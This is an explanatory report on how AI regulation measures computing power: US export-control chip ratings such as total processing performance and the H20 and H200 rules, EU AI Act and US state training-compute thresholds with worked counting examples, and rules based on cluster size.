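APP is nearly useless for rating AI chips. At a weight of 0.3, the H100's FP64 peak of 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s gives 20 WT, while the newer B300's peak of 1.25 × 10¹² gives 0.4. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it trains models. Licence applications for many other computers must still include an APP figure, according to regulations reprinted by the customs-rules website CustomsMobile, which last checked them in August 2026.

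### Total processing performance

In October 2022, the US government introduced a separate control for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that AI models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also argues that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

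The control is entry 3A090 in the Commerce Department's list of restricted goods. Its main measure, which the 2023 revision named total processing performance (TPP), is

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a wider running sum doesn't raise it. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. Data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually get the rating by multiplying the listed speed by the bit length.

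If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. If the manufacturer lists both dense and sparse speeds, the exporter uses the dense speed.

Multiplying the H100's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives 67 × 64 = 4,288 for FP64, 989 × 16 = 15,824 for BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 for FP8. Its TPP is the highest of these, 15,832. Using the sparse FP8 speed would double it. The basic limit of 4,800 corresponds to 600 × 10¹² operations per second at 8 bits or 300 × 10¹² at 16 bits, about 30% of the H100's speed.

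| Chip | Peak (10¹² operations per second) × bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 × 16 | 7,344 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 |
| Nvidia B300, eight-GPU server | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 |
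| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 |

### What the bit length corrects

Under a limit on operations per second alone, an H100 would rate twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Multiplying operations per second by the bit length gives almost the same rating in both formats, so a manufacturer can't change the rating much by advertising one format instead of the other.

CTP also gave shorter numbers less weight, but the reduction was too small. A 32-bit operation counted two thirds as much as a 64-bit one, whereas in TPP it counts half as much. If a chip performs twice as many operations at 32 bits as at 64, its TPP is the same at both lengths, but its CTP would have been a third higher at 32 bits.

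The correction for bit length fails when halving the length doesn't double the speed. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's only because its FP4 arithmetic is faster, which doesn't help a developer who trains in FP8. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in FP8 but 64,000 in BF16. In both cases the rule uses the higher value, which makes sense for a security control but can overstate the performance a particular buyer gets.

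TPP also leaves out memory, the connections between chips and the share of peak throughput that software can reach. Nvidia's products for China show how much these omissions matter.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and 600 gigabytes per second for connections to other chips, counting both directions and excluding most memory. The A100 just reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, also lists a category with lighter controls that started at only 8 × 10¹² operations per second.

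Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connections to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, an H100 with the same limit instead of the usual 900. Both chips kept their full speed for AI arithmetic, so a buyer who needed only one chip lost almost no performance.

The slower connections mattered more in a cluster, but good software could make up for much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and pretraining took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours. The useful throughput per chip was therefore

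6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

That is 86% of what Meta's H100s achieved in training Llama 3 405B. The comparison also reflects differences besides the chips, since DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the arithmetic and Meta trained a dense model on a cluster eight times as large. DeepSeek also had to set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 multiprocessors for communication. Still, the run shows that the 2022 rule left Chinese developers with a very capable training chip.

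### Performance density and the H20

The October 2023 revision removed the limit on connections, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their TPP alone. It also added a second measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

Without the limit on performance density, a company could have sold many small, efficient chips that each stayed below the 4,800 threshold but together matched a controlled one. The area used to calculate density includes only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding a cheap die made with an older process.

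The revision created two levels of control for data-centre chips.

| TPP | Performance density | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Higher |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Higher |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower |

For the lower level, exporters could notify the government under a new procedure instead of applying for an ordinary licence. The procedure also covered the RTX 4090 and other chips with a TPP above 4,800 that their makers didn't design or market for data centres. Consumer chips below 4,800 were not controlled. Nvidia soon introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 14,592 CUDA cores instead of 16,384. Reducing the original chip's TPP in the same proportion gives about 4,700, just under the limit.

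The H20 was Nvidia's main data-centre product for China under the new rule. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of about 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that TPP. If its TPP had been 1.3% higher, at 2,400, its density would have had to be under 1.6. The rule counts the whole area of a die even if much of its arithmetic hardware is switched off, so a large die helped the H20 qualify.

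Neither of the rule's measures involved memory. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second against 3.35 terabytes per second). It also restored the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips, since the government had dropped its limit on that speed.

| Compared with one H100 | H20 |
|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 119% |
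| Memory | 120% |
| Connections to other GPUs | 100% |

The rule sharply reduced each chip's training capacity but barely affected some kinds of inference. Training needs a lot of arithmetic, and a buyer would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic rate of one H100. Generating text for a few users depends mainly on memory bandwidth, as the roofline model predicts, so an H20 can be about 19% faster than an H100 at that task. SemiAnalysis similarly estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would be more than 20% faster at language model inference.

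This gap mattered more as developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the better ones.

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The order went directly to the company and didn't change the published TPP formula. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. That summer, the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

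### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, the government presumed it would reject licence applications for such chips. Under the new rule, it judges an application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

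The bandwidth limit covers all the ordinary working memory connected to the chip, inside or outside the package. The exporter can leave out memory that the chip reaches through its connections to other chips only if the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. The second limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed, because a chip can no longer qualify on its arithmetic speed alone.

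| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | No |

*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre hardware installer Introl, calculates the same TPP figures for the H200 and MI325X. The MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit, which the government apparently set to fit the existing chip.

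Other conditions make it hard to design a new chip to fit within the limits. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers only products already on sale in the United States when the government published the rule. Applicants also have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export.

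The volume limit has a similar effect. The total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may be at most half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 200,000 H200s to such customers, it can export up to 100,000 to China and Macau. A version made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States to qualify. Applicants also had to show that the exports wouldn't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers, and that the buyer would keep out military users, including those who rent the chips remotely.

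Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, argued in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The agency's 2023 rule had instead stressed keeping advanced chips away from China's military. These aims can conflict because each sale that earns revenue for an American company also gives a Chinese company more computing power.

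### The record of single-chip ratings

TPP is easier to check than CTP was. For some computers, a CTP calculation required confidential design details, and experts still disagreed about the result. An exporter can calculate the TPP of most chips from a public data sheet with one multiplication. The government has changed the limits and added conditions several times since 2022, but TPP is still speed multiplied by bit length.

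The calculation is less reliable when the chip's designer wants to hide what it is making. A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know how fast the finished chip will run. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a note to entry 3A090 for this reason. Under the note, manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest control unless, for example, an approved designer is responsible for it or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Although the transistor count is a poor measure of useful throughput, a manufacturer can verify it without trusting the customer's data sheet.

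When limits are clear, manufacturers also know exactly what they may sell. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to allow AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But Nvidia's A800 was on sale for about a year before the government restricted it, and the H20 for longer. The redesigns were legal, and Nvidia had a strong incentive to make them because of its large market in China.

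Nvidia's main objection is that the controls help its Chinese competitors. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called them a failure and said that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The drop shows that the policy cost Nvidia sales, but not whether Chinese developers had less computing power than they would have had without it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, which suggests that the controls had an effect.

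Supporters of strict controls see the H200 as a much larger concession than the H20. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Its TPP is 6.7 times as high, but its memory bandwidth is only 20% higher, so the gain would be large for training and small for some inference work. The H200 is also an unmodified product with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B. Export approval therefore gives Chinese developers a proven training chip, though its TPP is less than a third of the B300's.

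A rating for one chip still doesn't limit how many a buyer can connect, a weakness that GAO identified in 2000. About 110,000 H20s would match the peak BF16 speed of the 16,384 H100s in Meta's cluster. The H20s would cost more, use more electricity and lose more time to communication, but each chip would pass the 2023 limits.

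## Laws that count the operations in a training run

A company that linked 110,000 H20s could in principle repeat Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, without using any chip above the 2023 export limits. If the company then offered the model in Europe, it would be subject to the strictest rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, because the Act counts the operations used to train a model, regardless of which chips performed them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with a similar test.

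### The thresholds

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The law classes such a model as a systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

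A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training starts. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model won't be among the most advanced, but the provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces these criteria.

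The guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This figure applies to models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it.

In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition as California. So does the Illinois law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

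| Law | Operations | Second test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Enforceable; models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 |

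The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. In California, any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, but only developers above the revenue limit must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit of these larger companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the law's most notable difference from the other two. The revenue test exempts small firms from these additional requirements, including start-ups that have raised billions of dollars from investors but have few customers.

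### The Commission's two methods of counting

The AI Act doesn't explain how to count the operations, but the European Commission's guidelines describe two methods. Under the guidelines, a provider may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

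**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × average utilization**

The architecture-based method calculates the operations in one forward and backward pass and multiplies them by the number of passes. For most dense language models, this gives the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It uses 8,192 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% of their dense BF16 peak. The two methods give:

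- Architecture: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Hardware: 8,192 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The run is 16% below the EU's threshold. The methods agree because all the inputs are correct, but one wrong input in the hardware formula can put the result above the threshold.

| Input to the hardware formula | Result (10²⁴ FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 8.4 | No |
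| Utilization guessed at 30% | 6.3 | No |
| Utilization guessed at 50% | 10.5 | Yes |
| Utilization of 53%, which includes a repeated forward pass | 11.2 | Yes |
| Peak for sparse BF16 or dense FP8 | 16.8 | Yes |
| Share of time the GPUs were busy (95%) instead of utilization | 20.0 | Yes |

The last mistake is easy to make because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool uses the term "GPU utilization" for the share of time a GPU is running any program. A GPU can score 95% on that measure while most of its multiply-accumulators are idle. Errors can also make a run that exceeds the threshold appear to fall below it. If the company had trained in FP8 at 40% of the FP8 peak, the true total would be 16.8 × 10²⁴ operations, but using the BF16 peak in the formula would give half that, 8.4 × 10²⁴.

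The guidelines don't specify which number format the peak should refer to. Their worked example for the H100 uses the dense BF16 rating, 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and assumes 50% utilization. Assuming 50% for Beam's pretraining, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would wrongly put it above the threshold. Reflection's utilization figure of 21% excludes the time when training had stopped, so applying it to the full 21.9 days also gives too high a total, 5.5 × 10²⁴.

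The Commission's H100 example has a similar problem. Based on 370,000 GPU-hours, the Commission estimates that a developer used 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. By the architecture-based formula, that many operations would correspond to about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the Commission's list. Either the utilization was far below 50% or the GPU-hours included other work. The estimate is the highest of the eight that the Commission used to justify its threshold of 10²³.

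The architecture-based method is usually safer because developers know their parameters and tokens exactly, but the guidelines appear to misstate when the short formula applies. They limit it to models whose number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters exceeds that threshold by a factor of 12,000 even with texts of a million tokens. However, the arithmetic that the formula omits depends on how the length of the text compares with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The ratio of omitted to counted work is about text length ÷ (12 × width). For a model with a width of 2,048 reading a million tokens, the formula would omit about 41 times as much work as it counts. The Commission probably meant to write "width" instead of "number of parameters", since the same factor of a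 twelfth appears in this ratio.

Because of the 30% margin, the true total could be on either side of the threshold if an honest estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 14.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For example, a company that reports 8.4 × 10²⁴ could have used as many as 10.9 × 10²⁴. Providers below the threshold must keep monitoring their total as training continues.

### From operations to chip-hours

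An H100 running at 40% of its BF16 peak performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per hour, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for 293 days. The same work can take much more or less time on other chips or at other utilization rates.

| Chip and useful speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ operations (millions) | Days on 10,000 chips | Days on 1,000 chips |
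|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% of BF16 peak (396) | 7.0 | 29 | 293 |
| H100 at 20% of BF16 peak (198) | 14.0 | 59 | 585 |
| H800 in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining (343) | 8.1 | 34 | 337 |
| B300 in Beam's steady pretraining (472) | 5.9 | 25 | 245 |
| H20 at 40% of BF16 peak (59) | 46.9 | 196 | 1,955 |

All these figures are ten times as large for the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Neither threshold therefore corresponds to a fixed number of GPUs. A company with 1,000 H100s can cross the EU threshold in ten months, while one with 100,000 may never cross it if it trains many small models or uses the chips for inference. All four laws apply to the model's developer or provider, even if someone else owns the chips.

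At 30% of its peak FP8 throughput, Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, could reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 3.2 hours and that of 10²⁶ in 32 hours.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. If the price fell to $1.40, the same run would cost $98 million, and the Act would not have covered the model. The amended Act has only the operations threshold for models and the revenue test for companies, so falling chip prices no longer narrow its scope.

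### Operations at different precisions

The European Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. An FP4 operation therefore counts as much as a BF16 one, although a chip may perform it four or six times as fast. The US export rating instead multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length. If the AI Act weighted operations this way, switching a run from BF16 to FP4 would cut its total to a quarter.

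A law about models should count operations equally, whatever their precision. In Nvidia's test of Nemotron 3 Ultra, FP4 raised the loss only slightly, so each FP4 operation contributed almost as much to the finished model as a BF16 operation would have. Equal counting also prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by lowering the precision, and a training run on faster FP4 chips reaches it sooner.

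A smaller gap in the AI Act is that it measures training only in floating-point operations, while the state laws explicitly cover integer operations too. A provider that trained entirely in integers could argue that the presumption doesn't apply, though the Commission could still designate the model. The gap matters little in practice while developers train in floating-point formats.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and failed runs

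The figure of 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the invented example covers only pretraining. The EU's total also includes later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state laws count both of these and other "material modifications".

Suppose the company gives its model a round of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers totalling 2 trillion tokens, and the company trains it on half of those tokens. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. Generation adds 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations and training adds 0.6 × 10²⁴, for a new total of 9.4 × 10²⁴.

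Synthetic data can push the total over the threshold. Suppose a larger model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 1 trillion of the 14 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Generating those tokens took 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which raises the total from 9.4 × 10²⁴ to 10.2 × 10²⁴. The European Commission requires providers to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, including any text they later discard, unless the data are publicly accessible. It makes this exception because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. The company could therefore bring its total back down to 9.4 × 10²⁴ by publishing the synthetic text, without changing the model. The state laws don't address synthetic data, so it isn't clear whether "the original training run" includes generating it.

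DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate leaves out later training stages, part of the attention arithmetic and the work of generating any synthetic data, so the total may well exceed the threshold. Counting all the model's parameters instead of only the active ones would wrongly place it above the American thresholds too.

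The guidelines exclude several other kinds of work:

- tests of the finished model;
- research experiments that only teach the developers something;
- the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory;
- the training of a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate.

Under the second exclusion, the operations in a failed run don't count if the company discards the model and starts again, but they do count if it starts the next run from the failed model's parameters. The state laws have no rule for failed runs.

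The last exclusion matters most because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can acquire much of its ability with far fewer operations. The EU counts the operations used to generate unpublished outputs for distillation, but not those used to train the large model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the first version of New York's law expressly covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended definition doesn't mention them, and neither do the California and Illinois definitions.

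In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the threshold for a new systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. Much less training can remove a model's safeguards, so the rule is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Under California's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which probably excludes most companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model.

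### Better algorithms

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. If the number required halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁵.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms justify a lower threshold if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, while growing clusters justify a higher one if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models. The guidelines support the second aim, since they define high-impact capabilities relative to the best current models and state that this level is expected to rise. By this standard, a model that crossed the threshold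 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have a good case for exemption once the leading models use hundreds of times as many.

California's procedure is slower. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to change the law to adopt any update.

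### Computation at use

None of the four thresholds counts the operations a model performs after release. The invented 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning before answering, it uses 1,000 times as many operations and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is still 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can also run many copies of the model on one problem and keep the best answer.

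The EU deliberately limits its definition of cumulative compute to work done to improve the model "prior to deployment". The Commission can take longer reasoning after deployment into account only when it assesses a model's actual capabilities. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length counts as training in the EU and the three states, so the thresholds include the operations used for that training but not those a deployed model uses to reason.

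### The debate over training compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds, arguing that training compute is the best first filter available. More compute generally makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires at least a partly trained model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. They think crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer examination, and that the results of that examination, rather than the compute figure, should determine which safety measures a model needs.

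Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at a given scale. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used can improve it without much additional pretraining, and newer small models often beat older large ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than twenty times as many parameters. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10²⁴. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommends adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

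Later models support Hooker's point about fixed thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, less than a tenth of Llama 3 405B's total, but DeepSeek reported that it scored higher than Meta's model on difficult science and mathematics questions. The EU presumes that Llama 3 405B poses a systemic risk, but DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone falls well below the threshold. So does the pretraining of Beam, despite its 501 billion parameters. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to the EU's approach.

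These cases are consistent with Heim and Koessler, who call compute an imperfect proxy and compare it with the alternatives. DeepSeek's models benefited from a better design and newer methods, but a company with a larger cluster can use the same methods to train a stronger model. Compute is therefore still a useful sign of which developers are near the frontier at any one time. It is much less useful for comparing models from different years, as a fixed legal threshold does.

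Their claim that outsiders can verify training compute has also proved only partly correct. Anyone can check the total for a model whose developer publishes its parameter count and number of training tokens. For a closed model, an outsider has to estimate the total from the hardware, and the estimate can be several times too high, as it would be for Beam. A regulator with access to the company's records could get a much more accurate figure.

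A first filter that catches too many models does less harm than one that misses a dangerous model, because a later examination can release those caught unnecessarily. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, and it describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The three American state laws have no such exception, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

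## Rules and proposals based on cluster size or number of chips

A law based on operation counts applies to models, so a company can own any number of chips without coming under it. Other rules apply to the hardware itself, however it is used. Their supporters point out that chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and argue that a regulator can act before a training run begins because a cluster takes months to build. The second argument gets stronger as clusters grow. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours, so a regulator who learned of a run only when it started would have little time to respond.

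### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models, but it also covered clusters. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. The Commerce Department was to define "large". Until it did, the duty applied to a cluster with all of these features:

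- The machines were together in a single data centre.
- A network of over 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

A cluster with that maximum, running at 40% utilization, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the order's two thresholds are reasonably consistent. But the order didn't specify which number format to use for the maximum or whether to include sparsity, and the number of GPUs needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends heavily on both.

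| Chip | Dense BF16 | Dense FP8 | Highest advertised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 25,300 (sparse FP8) |
| B300, eight-GPU server | 44,400 | 22,200 | 5,600 (sparse FP4) |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,000 (FP4 for inference) |

The phrase "for training AI" is a good reason not to use the last column, but it doesn't determine whether to use BF16 or FP8. Reflection used 6,144 B300s for Beam, in the slightly faster version found in Nvidia's GB300 racks. They would reach 15% of the threshold in BF16 and 31% in FP8, but more than 100% in sparse FP4. Meta's 16,384 H100s would have been below the threshold by any rating.

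In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed permanent conditions. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the new test for clusters. The test kept the figure of 10²⁰ but added "without sparsity", which ruled out sparse ratings. It also raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The quoted test still does not specify a number format, so reaching the threshold would take 25,000 Rubin GPUs in BF16 but only about 2,900 in dense FP4.

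The agency expected to update the figures as technology advanced. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the use of computing thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the agency had adopted the proposal.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

US controls on AI chips concentrated on China and a few other countries until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule. The rule determined who could import advanced chips and how many, where buyers could install them and how they had to secure them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented it as a way to simplify licensing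 for large and small orders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the national quotas in total processing performance (TPP), an export rating equal to a chip's speed times the bit length of its numbers. Officials described these quotas to the public as numbers of H100s. Suppose a country had a quota of 100 million TPP and used it all on one type of chip.

| Chip | Number within the quota | Total FP8 speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Total BF16 speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
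|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6,316 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| B300, eight-GPU server | 1,851 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Rubin | 714 | 12.5 | 2.9 |

The country could import only about a ninth as many Rubins as H100s, so the quota would not allow more computing power as chips got faster. But a country that chose B300s would get a third less FP8 speed than one that chose H100s, because the B300's TPP is based on its FP4 speed. Countries would also have had a reason to prefer older chips for BF16 work, although older chips use more electricity for the same work.

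AI companies disagreed about the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called it essential for competing with China and stopping smugglers, and asked the government to strengthen it. Others in the industry and some allied countries protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally remove most of the text until November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document states that the government never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how national quotas would have worked.

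### The limit on remote access

The same document introduced a limit based on hardware. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could usually rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export.

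Since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, 222 B300s in eight-GPU servers or 86 Rubins. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 10.1 million TPP, so two racks exceed the threshold.

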